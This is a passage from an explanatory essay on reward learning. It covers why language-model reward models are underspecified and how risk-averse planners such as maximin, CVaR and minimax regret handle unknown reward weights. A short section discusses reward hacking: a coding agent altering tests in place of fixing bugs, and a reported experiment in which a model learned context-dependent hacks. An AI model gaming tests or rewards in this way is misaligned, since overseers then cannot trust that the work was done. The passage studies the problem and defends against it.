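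## Do reward models for language models have the same gap?

For a language model, a course of behaviour is a response to a prompt, the text that a user types. Developers gather a finite set of prompts, have language models write two or more responses to each, and ask people or another language model which is better. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that scores a response to a prompt. The reward model starts as a copy of a pretrained language model, one already trained on a large amount of ordinary text, so it can score responses to prompts unlike any in the comparisons. However, the comparisons don't guarantee that those scores are right.

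### A linear reward whose features have no names

The usual design resembles the robot's reward. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, describe how the language model turns a prompt x and a response y into a long list of numbers h(x, y), called the hidden representation. The reward is

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y),

where u is a list of weights. Training adjusts both u and the network that produces h, so as to make the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model.

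The delivery robot's designer chose the features and could print the posterior for the ice weight. Nobody chose the features of a language model's reward model, and the individual entries of h may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. A developer who froze h could still calculate which changes of u leave every answer's probability the same, but the result would be a list of numbers without labels such as "ice" or "legal advice".

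Some researchers try to name the features. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a hidden representation as a larger set of features, with only a few active at a time. A named feature would help a developer see what the reward model values, but the feature's weight alone wouldn't show whether any person's answer had influenced it.

Finding the gap therefore requires comparing reward models that fit the same data. If several of them agree on held-out preference comparisons but disagree on other responses, the data did not determine the reward for those responses, a problem machine-learning researchers call underspecification.

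### Twenty-five reward models from the same comparisons

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then trained each copy as a reward model five times, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

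The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their average accuracy was 71.4% for summaries of Reddit posts (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% for conversations with an assistant (standard deviation 0.6 points).

The researchers then used each reward model to pick the best of several responses. With 16 responses, reward models from different pretraining runs picked different ones more than half the time. Near ties could explain some of this, but each reward model also scored the other's top pick much lower than its own. As a language model trained on one of the rewards, the reward models' scores for its outputs agreed less and less. This effect was strongest when the penalty for moving away from the language model's original behaviour was small.

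Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more with each other than with those from other runs. This suggests that pretraining determines what the comparisons leave open, as the prior did for the robot's ice weight.

### When the whole ensemble is wrong

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by averaging them. Each model's scores for the responses to a prompt can all shift by a different constant from other models' scores without changing its predictions, so the minimum or median across models has little meaning. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training term that pulls the scores of each pair of responses towards a sum of zero.

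Ensembles of five reward models did help. In the summarisation task, responses chosen by a single large reward model beat the original language model's responses 85.3% of the time, as scored by an even larger reward model. This win rate rose to 87.3% for ensembles whose members shared one pretraining run and to 90% for ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs.

But training on an ensemble still led to strange behaviour. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the comparisons, so people did not prefer them on average. Three of the five ensemble members also led to more lists when used alone. In the summarisation task, training doubled the length of the summaries, although preferred summaries were only slightly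 longer than rejected ones.

A short calculation shows why the ensemble gave no warning. Suppose each of five reward models has an error with variance 1 on an unfamiliar response, and any two of the errors have correlation ρ. Then

variance of the average's error = ρ + (1 − ρ)/5, and expected variance between the five scores = 1 − ρ.

If the errors are independent, averaging reduces the typical error from 1 to 0.45, and the scores visibly disagree. If the correlation ρ between errors is 0.8, the typical error falls only to 0.92, while the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.45. Subtracting that standard deviation as a penalty would be too little to offset the typical error, and even an unlimited number of members would leave an error of 0.89. The ensemble in the two-room grid world worked because its members' errors in unvisited cells were nearly independent. Reward models that start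 from similar pretraining and are trained on the same comparisons are more likely to make the same mistakes.

Newer reward models also differ in how they score the same answer. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models based on Google's Gemma with the same data and settings, and the ten gave widely different scores to the same answer about who created Superman. Some of that spread may be harmless, since adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change how it ranks answers.

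Banerjee and colleagues then penalise a language model for departing from its original behaviour, with a larger penalty where the reward models disagree more. In a toy problem with three possible responses, ordinary optimisation did worse than the starting policy in 39% of runs, and their method did so in 0.15%. They also prove that their method is no more likely than the ordinary one to do worse than the starting policy. The proof assumes that each estimated reward equals the true reward plus independent noise with mean zero. This assumption excludes the failure that Eisenstein and colleagues found, where most of the ensemble shares a bias towards lists.

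Ensembles also need less compute than they used to, which may make shared errors more likely. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes methods that train many scoring heads on one shared network, add small sets of trainable weights to it, or average the weights of several reward models. Such ensembles usually share a pretraining run, and in the 2023 experiments ensembles of that kind did worse than those whose members were pretrained separately.

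### Rewording, new domains and other languages

Leading reward models score 95% or more on RewardBench, a standard held-out set of comparisons, according to *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025). Wu and colleagues applied 28 changes to the benchmark's prompts and responses that should not alter which response is better, such as paraphrasing, adding typing errors or renaming the variables in a program. Of the seven leading reward models that output a score, the one most accurate on the original benchmark lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

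In every mathematics problem in RewardBench, the correct solution puts its answer in a box and the incorrect one puts it under the heading "Answer", so correctness and format always vary together. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, reward models' accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%.

They also trained their own reward models on a dataset of open-ended conversations. The table shows how often two of these models ranked a pair correctly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The second model had an extra training term for paraphrases.

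| Type of comparison | Standard model, original text | Standard model, altered text | Paraphrase-trained, original text | Paraphrase-trained, altered text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Mathematics and code | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The training data contained no explicit mathematics or code, so 86.6% looks like successful transfer to a new domain. The drop to 65.9% suggests that part of that score came from surface features. Some of the changes, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of a correct program, are deliberately misleading and lower the averages. But paraphrasing alone reduced the standard model's score by between 4.9 and 11.8 points.

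The paraphrase-trained model minimises

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²,

where s is the human score for response y, y′ is a paraphrase of y, and α sets how much the second term counts. The second term needs no new human answers because the designers already know that rewording a response should not change its value. In effect, they set an otherwise unknown weight to zero, which is correct for wording and would be wrong for ice. Training on paraphrases also helped with the other kinds of change, but the model became slightly less accurate on the original text. On safety questions, it was less accurate on the altered text too. The same fragility concerns roboticists, and *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) proposes a measure of how often one wording of a goal makes a robot's behaviour count as a success and another makes it count as a failure.

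Razin and colleagues show that a small design choice can also affect how well a reward model works outside its training data. They compared the usual reward model with an implicit one, whose reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the trained language model's probability of writing a response and the original model's. They trained both kinds on the same comparisons, with the same objective and from the same six language models. The usual kind more often did better on paraphrased or translated responses, but the implicit kind did about as well or better on mathematics and code.

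The explanation is similar to the one for a feature that never varied. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an implicit reward depends heavily on the particular tokens in a response. Razin and colleagues prove that in some settings an implicit reward model can't generalise to tokens that were absent from training. The usual kind of reward model can generalise to them if pretraining has given similar representations to responses with similar meanings.

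Another test is whether a reward learned in English works in other languages. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) used the reward implicit in an English-trained model to rank responses in English and four other languages. Its accuracy was 71% for English, 69% for French, 67% for German, 62% for Russian and 61% for Spanish. Training on more languages helps. *mR3* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 85.04% on multilingual comparisons for a model trained on many languages, and a smaller gap between English and the rest. The two papers used different tests, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the benefit of multilingual training.

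Accuracy can't reveal every problem with how reward models score different languages. If a reward model gave every Thai response two extra points, the bonus would cancel out whenever both responses being compared were in Thai, but it would matter if a language model could choose which language to answer in. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) therefore examines the scores themselves, including those of four reward models, on professional translations of the same items in 23 languages.

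A model's own confidence may not reveal the problem either. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 multilingual decision models and found that outside English their confidence fell only about half as much as their accuracy. If reward models behave the same way, a method that relies on their confidence will be overconfident in the languages where they are least accurate.

### Transferring preferences without new labels

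Developers often have plenty of text from a new domain but no human preferences about it. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes a method for this situation called DIAL, which uses labelled comparisons from a source domain and unlabelled prompts and responses from the target domain. The network has two outputs that are trained together. The reward output learns from the source comparisons. The other output, the critic, learns to tell the two domains apart using the network's hidden representation, while the network learns to make them indistinguishable.

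The method aims to minimise both terms on the right of the following bound:

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) · W.

K limits how fast the reward can change with the input, and W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move one domain's distribution to match the other. The bound has no term for differences in people's preferences between the two domains. Suppose people want short answers in casual chat and long ones in legal advice. Unlabelled legal answers don't show this, and making the two domains look alike would carry the preference for short answers over to legal advice.

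The method worked well where such differences could not arise. Wu and Choudhury machine-translated Reddit questions and answers into Korean, Thai and Chinese, so the preferences were the same in every language. DIAL raised average accuracy over nine tests from 62% to 66%, which matched reward models trained on labelled comparisons in the target language. In another test, they trained on Reddit text rewritten in formal language and tested on the original noisy text, and accuracy rose from 67% to 70%. With only ten labelled safety comparisons and 130,000 unlabelled examples of the same kind, accuracy rose from about 85% to 92%.

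The hardest test was the move from short argument fragments to full student essays, whose quality may depend on features that fragments lack, such as how well the parts fit together. DIAL raised the rank correlation between predicted and human scores from 0.508 to 0.556, about a seventh of the way to the 0.855 reached by a model trained on labelled essays. A simpler method, which also trained the network to reproduce the preferred source responses, did about as well.

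### From chat to agentic tasks

Language models can also act as agents that run programs and edit files. Suppose a reward model is trained only on people's comparisons of chat responses, then used to score a coding agent that can either fix a bug or alter the test that detects it. None of the chat responses altered a test, so the comparisons don't directly show whether people would mind. The reward model may still give the alteration a low score if the alteration's hidden representation resembles those of dishonest chat responses that people rejected. This would be like inferring a customer's feelings about ice from their feelings about lawn, except that the correlation would come from pretraining. Testing the reward model on chat prompts couldn't show whether the inference was right.

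There is some evidence that a language model can behave differently in the two settings. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a post about an experiment that used only reinforcement learning, reports that a model learned context-dependent reward hacks, which are ways of getting a high reward that the designer did not intend. The model sometimes found new hacks in new environments, but it did not become more broadly misaligned. A test of its general conduct could therefore have looked reassuring while the model continued to exploit tasks that made hacking easy.

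This result is consistent with a gap in the training questions, but it has other possible explanations. The reward in the hackable tasks may have been wrong, and the model may have learned which tasks reward hacking. Even with a good reward, a policy can learn separate habits for separate contexts, much as the CoinRun agents learned to run right. To distinguish these cases, a developer could apply the check that Tien and colleagues used on robots and see whether the reward model scores the hack above the honest solution.

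### Does choosing the comparisons help?

Active selection has had mixed results for language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The selection rule first picked the prompts on which the language model was most uncertain, then the pairs of responses with the largest difference in implicit reward. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, this gave no significant improvement in win rate over random choice, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

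The rule did sometimes prevent damage. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained to be harmless, random selection lowered its scores on seven general benchmarks by about 10 points on average because some runs collapsed. The size of the drop depended on the judge. With active selection, the scores barely changed. The benefit was much smaller for the other models of similar size.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had more success. Thirty language models wrote responses to each prompt, and a selection rule picked two for a judge to compare. The researchers then trained new reward models on the results and tested them on RewardBench 2, whose comparisons were not in the selection pool. Models trained on random pairs scored 0.568. A rule that picked the most uncertain pairs raised the score to 0.587, but the researchers treat differences under 0.02 as noise.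 Two older rules designed to find the best response did worse than random selection. The best new rule, which picks pairs where one response could plausibly be much better than the other, reached 0.629.

The two studies may disagree because their responses came from different sources. Oh and colleagues took all their responses from the model they were training, so the responses may have been too similar for the choice of pair to matter much. The other study used responses from thirty different models. These differ more in quality, which makes them easier to compare correctly.

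Variety also matters for the reward model. Melikidze and colleagues tested a method that pairs responses from a small and a large Qwen model and assumes that the large model's response is better. A reward model trained on these pairs scored only 0.390 on RewardBench 2, although a language model trained directly on them did very well on four other benchmarks. The researchers blame the low score on a lack of diversity. Because the same two models wrote every pair, any other difference between their writing always coincides with the difference in quality, so the reward model may have learned to recognise the large model's style.

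Both studies tested their models on prompts outside the selection pool, but neither tested whether selection can fill a known gap. The seven benchmarks used by Oh and colleagues measure abilities such as reasoning, not whether the model has learned a preference. Melikidze and colleagues used every prompt in the pool and chose only which responses to compare, though they suggest choosing the prompts too as a next step. Unlike the rule in the Reddit experiment by Ellis and colleagues, neither study's selection rule took the deployment prompts into account. Language models supplied all the preference labels in both studies.

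## How can an agent plan while part of the reward is unknown?

A robot that meets ice for the first time may have nobody to ask, so it has to choose a route using its current posterior. In the winter example, route A takes 10 minutes and crosses 4 metres of ice, while route B takes 12 minutes and has no ice. A is therefore better by 2 + 4w_ice, where w_ice is the ice weight. The summer answers did not change that weight's prior, N(0,1).

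Maximising expected reward doesn't help here because, with a linear reward, it amounts to planning with the mean weights. The robot would take A whether the standard deviation of the ice weight were 0.01 or 100. Uncertainty starts to matter if the robot can learn more before it commits, because it then has a reason to wait. Without that chance, it needs a different rule. Risk-averse planning chooses behaviour that does acceptably under the unfavourable reward functions that remain plausible. Its main versions lead to different choices between routes A and B.

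### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed a risk-averse planner for robots whose designer writes the reward by hand. They assume the designer has certain training environments in mind and chooses a reward that works well there. The written reward is then evidence about which behaviour is good in those environments, and the robot shouldn't take it literally anywhere else. Inverse reward design is their name for the problem of inferring the true reward from the written one.

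Let w̃ be the written weights and w* the true ones. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. The model of the designer is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃),

where β now represents how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule then gives

p(w* | w̃) ∝ p(w*) exp(β w* · φ̃) / Z(w*),

where Z(w*) adds up the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

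Suppose the summer robot can take 12 minutes on pavement or 9 minutes across 5 metres of lawn, and the designer can write only two rewards, one for each route. The designer writes the one that produces the pavement route. With β = 1, a designer whose true lawn weight is −1 would do this 88% of the time, and one whose lawn weight is −0.2 would do it 12% of the time. In this case, the robot learns the same amount from the written reward as from one answer to a preference query about the two routes. No summer route has ice, so φ̃ contains no ice whichever reward the designer writes, and the posterior for the ice weight equals its prior, as it would after the query.

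Computing Z(w*) is hard because the software has to find the best behaviour for each reward that the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of those rewards. The other sums over trajectories instead of rewards, which amounts to treating the training behaviour as β demonstrations from the designer and applying inverse reinforcement learning.

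### Lavaland

The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world with four kinds of terrain: dirt, grass, lava and the target. The robot should reach the target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. A program simulated the designer, and they counted the runs in which the robot entered lava.

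In the simplest version, the robot had an indicator for each terrain, including lava, so the lava weight was unknown in the same way as the ice weight. A robot that took the written reward literally could drive through lava to reach the target, while a robot with a posterior and a worst-case planner went around the lava. In a variant, the robot had two sensors whose readings had always matched in training, but lava gave a grass reading on one and a target reading on the other. The robot with the worst-case planner headed for the target that gave a target reading on both sensors.

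In the harder versions, each cell produced 50 measurements whose distribution depended on the terrain, with no indicator for lava. The designer had values in mind for the three familiar terrains (1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass) but forgot about lava. In the raw-observation version, the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 sample measurements from these terrains. Many linear rewards lead to the same behaviour on the familiar terrains but give lava different values, so the cautious robot still avoided lava, and the results were much like those of the simple versions.

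In the classifier version, a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on those labels. Every method did much worse. A classifier with no class for lava must assign it to another class, and a single lava cell labelled as a target is enough to attract the robot. The label also discards much of what made the cell unusual, so the planner has less information that would lead it to avoid the cell.

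The experiments used small maps, and the researchers chose their planner in a preliminary comparison on the two indicator tasks. The results show that the approach can work when the posterior represents the unknown terrain properly. Because the designer was simulated, they don't show how well human designers fit the model.

### One worst case per route or one per step

The Lavaland planner draws a set of weight lists w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and chooses the trajectory with the best worst case:

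choose ξ to maximise min_i w_i · Φ(ξ).

This rule is called maximin. A stricter version finds the worst case separately for each step and adds up the results:

choose ξ to maximise Σ_t min_i w_i · φ(s_t),

where φ(s_t) lists the features of the state at step t. In the preliminary comparison, the choice between these two made the biggest difference, and the version with a worst case for each step was substantially more robust.

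Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is a side effect of sampling. Suppose a route crosses three unfamiliar terrains, and each sampled weight list has an independent 10% chance of strongly penalising each terrain. With 50 samples, there is a 98% chance that every terrain is penalised by at least one sample, which is all the per-step planner needs. To recognise the worst case, the per-route planner needs one sample that penalises all three terrains, and the chance that any of the 50 does so is only 5%.

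However, the per-step planner can combine weights that no person could hold at once. In the summer when wet ground and lawn always coincided, the answers fixed the sum of their weights at −1. A route with a metre of wet pavement and a metre of dry lawn must therefore have a total reward of exactly −1. If each weight could lie anywhere between −2 and 1, the per-step planner would score each metre at −2, or −4 in total, because it assumes a customer who hates wet ground at one step and a customer who hates lawn at the next. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also applies caution at every step, but to a posterior over the dynamics instead of the reward.

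### The reference point

Unlike planning by expected reward, worst-case planning (maximin) can also depend on where each candidate reward's zero is set, because it compares scores across candidates. Those zeros are arbitrary, since adding a constant to the reward of every trajectory changes no preference.

Suppose the robot treats ice weights from −2 to 2 as plausible. Route A scores −10 + 4w_ice, which is −18 in the worst case, 6 below B's constant −12, so maximin chooses B. Now suppose the designer records ice relative to the 4 metres on route A, so that A has 0 and B has −4. A's score minus B's is still 2 + 4w_ice for every ice weight. But A now scores −10 whatever the weight, and B scores −12 − 4w_ice, which falls to −20 for a customer who likes ice (w_ice = 2), so maximin chooses A.

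Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. The first gives the starting state a score of zero, which makes a very uncertain robot tend to stay where it is. The second gives a score of zero to the average features of the behaviour in training, so the robot falls back on what it would have done in training. The third compares each trajectory's score with the scores of all the other available trajectories under the same weights. The training average worked best, and the researchers think this is because the test maps usually still had a route like those in training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

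The delivery robot's summer average contains no ice, so this reference point favours B. If every training route had crossed 4 metres of ice, the new ice-free route would count as the risky one under the same method. The method steers the robot away from unfamiliar conditions, which is useful only where the familiar behaviour was safe.

### Averaging over the worst outcomes

A planner that works with samples can also become more cautious just because it draws more of them. N(0,1) has no lower bound, so the lowest sampled ice weight tends to fall as the number of samples grows. The lowest of 10 samples is about −1.5 on average and the lowest of 1,000 is about −3.2, which lowers A's worst advantage over B from about −4 to about −11.

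Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead, a measure from finance. For a continuous quantity X, such as the reward of a policy under an uncertain reward function, it is

CVaR_α[X] = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α[X]],

where VaR_α[X] is the value that X falls below with probability 1 − α. With α = 0.9, CVaR is the mean of the worst 10% of outcomes. More samples make the estimate more precise without making the robot systematically more cautious.

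In the winter example, A's advantage over B has a 10% chance of falling below −3.1, and it averages about −5.0 over those worst cases. B is the reference point, with an advantage of zero, so CVaR also chooses B. The robot would have to average over about the worst 70% of outcomes, rather than the worst 10%, for A to break even.

A planner could maximise the threshold itself, the −3.1, but that would ignore how bad the outcomes beyond it are. Finding the policy with the best threshold is also computationally intractable in general, whereas Brown and colleagues turn CVaR into a linear program that software can solve efficiently. Their planner maximises

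λ · E[X] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[X],

where λ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much the average counts. The delivery robot would take A if λ were above about 0.72.

In one test, a factory had to decide when to replace ageing machine parts. Doing nothing had a low expected cost but a small chance of a very high one, and this risk grew as the machine aged. With λ = 1, the planner never replaced anything. With λ = 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest of four stages and sometimes in the middle two. The cautious policies had slightly lower expected reward but greatly reduced the worst losses.

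The second test was closer to the ice problem. A robot saw one demonstration in a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator kept to the white ones, but the demonstration didn't cover a corner from which the shortest way out led through red. Brown and colleagues applied CVaR first to the robot's own reward and then to the difference between its reward and the demonstrator's. As in the first test, the reference point determined which behavior counted as cautious. With λ = 0 and the same posterior, the robot using its own reward took a short cut through one red cell, because some plausible rewards penalized white cells too and a long detour would then score badly. The robot compared with the demonstrator avoided red altogether, because the demonstrator had never entered it.

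The worst outcomes for both versions were better than those for a maximin method and a method that ignored risk. The researchers measured these outcomes across samples from the robot's own posterior, so the comparison shows that the planner achieves what it optimises but can't show that the posterior was right.

### Minimising the largest regret

A third rule avoids the reference-point problem by comparing each policy with the best policy under the same reward. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define it in three stages. Take a policy f and a set 𝓡 of possible rewards, and write V(f, r) for the value of f under the reward r:

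- the regret of f under r is max_g V(g, r) − V(f, r), where g ranges over all policies;
- the maximum regret of f is its largest regret for any r in 𝓡;
- the minimax-regret policy is the one with the smallest maximum regret.

Adding a constant to a reward changes both values by the same amount, so the constant cancels. The rule also guarantees that if the chosen policy has a maximum regret of δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any reward in the set.

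For ice weights from −2 to 2, the most the robot can lose by taking A is 6, when the weight is −2. The most it can lose by taking B is 10, when the weight is 2 and the customer enjoys the ice. Minimax regret therefore chooses A. With two options, the rule always chooses as if A's advantage were at the midpoint of its range, here halfway between −6 and 10. For a range centred on the prior mean, that is the same choice as maximising expected reward. (If the robot may choose at random, its best policy is to take A on 62.5% of deliveries, which limits its average loss to 3.75.)

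The table shows each rule's choice when the designer measures ice from two different zero points. The robot must choose one route outright.

| Rule | Ice measured from 0 metres | Ice measured from 4 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | A | A |
| Maximin | B | A |
| CVaR, worst 10% | B | A |
| Minimax regret | A | A |

Minimax regret is consistent, but it gives a customer's possible love of ice as much weight as a possible hatred of it. If the designer knows that nobody likes ice and narrows the range to between −2 and 0, the most the robot can lose by taking B falls from 10 to 2, and the rule switches to B. In this example, rough knowledge of people's preferences matters more than the choice of decision rule.

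In tests on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, Regan and Boutilier found that minimax-regret policies lost much less true reward than maximin policies. When minimax regret was also used to choose questions in a simulated computing centre, answers about only 12% of the state-action pairs brought regret almost to zero, while the maximin version used answers about 68%. Exact solutions took so much computation that they were feasible only for small problems, though an approximation had an average error well under 10%. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) offers a faster method and notes that the problem is intractable in general.

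*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same criterion to choose training levels instead of rewards. The true reward is available during training, so software can search for levels where the agent's regret is high. In a maze experiment where only 1% of the underlying levels had the cheese outside the corner, agents trained this way still learned to pursue the cheese, while agents trained on randomly drawn levels did not.

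### What the posterior has to contain

An agent following any of these rules relies on a posterior or a set of plausible rewards, and it can be cautious only about the rewards included there. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, ask what posterior an agent should use when two sources disagree. For example, Alice tells her assistant she wants the shortest flight, but her past bookings suggest she wants the cheapest. If the assistant is confident in both sources, Bayes' rule gives a poor answer, because every candidate reward makes the evidence from one source very unlikely. They prefer that the assistant retreat to a broader posterior, and they propose four requirements for it.

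The posterior should include rewards that take each feature's weight from either source, in case each source is wrong about different features. It should also include intermediate trade-offs. For example, Alice can choose between flights costing $1, $2, $6 and $9 that last 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours respectively. One extreme view of her preferences favours the cheapest flight and the other favours the shortest, so a posterior containing only those two views would rule out the possibility that she likes a middle flight most. If the two sources lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the posterior should lead to it too, so that the robot can still get things done. If they lead to different behaviours, the posterior should give each behaviour about the same probability.

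The first and third requirements can conflict. In one test, a robot could irreversibly turn flour into dough or pasta, and dough into cake or toast. One source gave 3 points for cake and none for toast, the other gave 3 for toast and none for cake, and both gave 1 for pasta. If each weight may come from either source, cake and toast may both be worthless and pasta best, so the robot should save the flour. But neither source would have led the robot to make pasta, so if the sources are right about behaviour, it should make dough. None of the seven methods tested fully met all the requirements.

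Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that, to plan in a new environment, an agent needs a posterior that contains the true reward. A reward that merely produces the right behaviour in the old environment isn't enough, because rewards that agreed in training can disagree in the new one. Combining rewards from several sources doesn't guarantee that the posterior contains the true reward. If two designers both wrote their rewards in summer and gave ice a weight of zero, every combination of their weights also gives ice zero. The robot needs the argument from inverse reward design to recognise that neither designer had any basis for choosing zero.

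### Measuring what the answers leave open

A planner may have no trustworthy prior at all. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use only the feasible set, which contains every reward that is consistent with the person's answers. They choose the output x, which could be a policy or a prediction, that minimises the largest loss over this set:

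I = min_x max_{r in feasible set} L(r, x).

If x is a policy and L is its regret in the deployment environment, this is minimax regret. The value I measures how uninformative the answers are for the task. Skalse and colleagues asked whether all the feasible rewards lead to the same decision. Lazzati and Metelli replace that yes-or-no test with the size of the possible loss, so a disagreement between two nearly equal options no longer counts as a failure. If I is too large, the designer should collect more answers or accept a weaker guarantee.

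The Rob-ReL algorithm handles the narrower task of estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest differences between the two policies that the feasible set allows and reports the midpoint. In a toy driving problem with six pieces of feedback, the difference could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL reported 0.2 with a maximum error of 0.82, and the true value was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary reward from the feasible set, as many methods do, could have doubled the maximum error to 1.64.

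For routes A and B with ice weights from −2 to 2, the same calculation gives an estimate of 2 and a maximum error of 8. A maximum error that large shows that the summer answers aren't enough to choose between the routes, which held-out accuracy could never show. But the 8 depends entirely on the limits on the ice weight, and without them the maximum error would be infinite.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, limit the set in a different way. They assume that the true reward has a correlation of ρ with a written one in the situations that a trusted reference policy visits, and they plan for the worst such reward. They prove that the true improvement over the reference policy is at least

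ρG − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − G²),

where G is the improvement in the written reward, χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the reference policy's, and both rewards have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. With ρ = 0.8 and G = 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.2 if χ² is 2, but it becomes a possible loss of 0.4 if χ² is 5. In five test environments, their policies had better worst cases than those of an earlier method that penalised departures from the reference policy. The guarantee doesn't cover policies that go anywhere the reference policy never went, because nothing limits the true reward there. If the reference policy is a summer one, the robot can keep the guarantee only by staying off the ice.

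### The cost of caution

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would steer around an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as around lava. A robot that always takes B wastes 2 minutes on every delivery if the customer doesn't mind ice, but saves the equivalent of 10 minutes if the ice weight is −3. If every customer is one kind or the other, B is better on average when more than one in six dislikes ice this much.

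The right amount of caution therefore depends on the stakes, which is why Brown and colleagues' method includes λ. They argue that a car should treat a strange object on the road as a hazard, while a vacuum cleaner needs little caution about a strange pattern on the floor. A planner can also vary its caution by feature. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that a robot can imitate the demonstrator where it is uncertain about the weights and still outperform the demonstrator where it is confident about them. If someone is available to answer, the robot can ask about an unfamiliar option instead of avoiding it, as in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method for repairing a written reward.

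A harder problem is that new environments differ from old ones in many ways, most of them unimportant. Suppose a new route saves 5 minutes and crosses one metre each of several unfamiliar surfaces, whose weights have independent N(0,1) priors. A maximin planner that allows weights down to −2 subtracts 2 minutes for each surface, so it rejects the route once there are three. A planner that uses CVaR over the worst 10% of cases subtracts about 1.75 times the square root of the number of surfaces, because the customer is unlikely to hate them all. It accepts up to eight. With 100 surfaces, the penalties are 200 minutes and about 18, so CVaR also rejects the route, even if most of the surfaces don't matter to the customer.

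The designer could add a prior that most unfamiliar features don't matter. The robot would then move freely, but it would also be less cautious about ice. The summer answers don't distinguish ice from a new colour of paint, so the robot would need another source of information to learn which one matters.

Experiments on uncertain outcomes, rather than uncertain rewards, give some idea of the downside of risk-averse planning. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) tested CVaR planners in four simulated environments with dangerous areas. In a task that involved pushing an object past obstacles, the planners reduced collisions by roughly 40%, but there was a sharp trade-off between safety and completing the task.

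### When the posterior is wrong

Risk-averse planning gives little protection if the posterior is too narrow. If the designer had set the prior standard deviation of the ice weight to 0.2 instead of 1, A's advantage, averaged over the worst 10% of outcomes, would be 0.6, and the CVaR planner would take the icy route. It does so whenever the standard deviation is below about 0.28. If weight decay has reduced a network's ice weight to zero, the planner has only one candidate reward, so all the rules in the table choose A. Using several networks that share the same mistake gives no more protection, as the ensembles of reward models showed.

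The true reward may also be missing from the set of rewards the agent considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that represents terrain by its red, green and blue colour values. Probably no weighted sum of the three would score every terrain correctly, so the worst case over all such sums may be very different from the real worst case. The guarantees of Lazzati and Metelli and of Liu and colleagues also assume that the true reward is in their set. Brown and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety.

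A larger set reduces this danger but makes the robot more timid. Another precaution is to limit how powerfully the agent can optimise. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed reward for outcomes leads to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The theorem is abstract and doesn't give the right limit for a particular robot.

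## In which environments should the questions be asked?

A cautious planner can keep the delivery robot off the ice, but caution doesn't reveal whether the customer minds ice. To learn that, someone has to offer the customer a choice that involves ice. If no such choice can arise in the environment where the robot collects its answers, it has to collect some of them in another environment.

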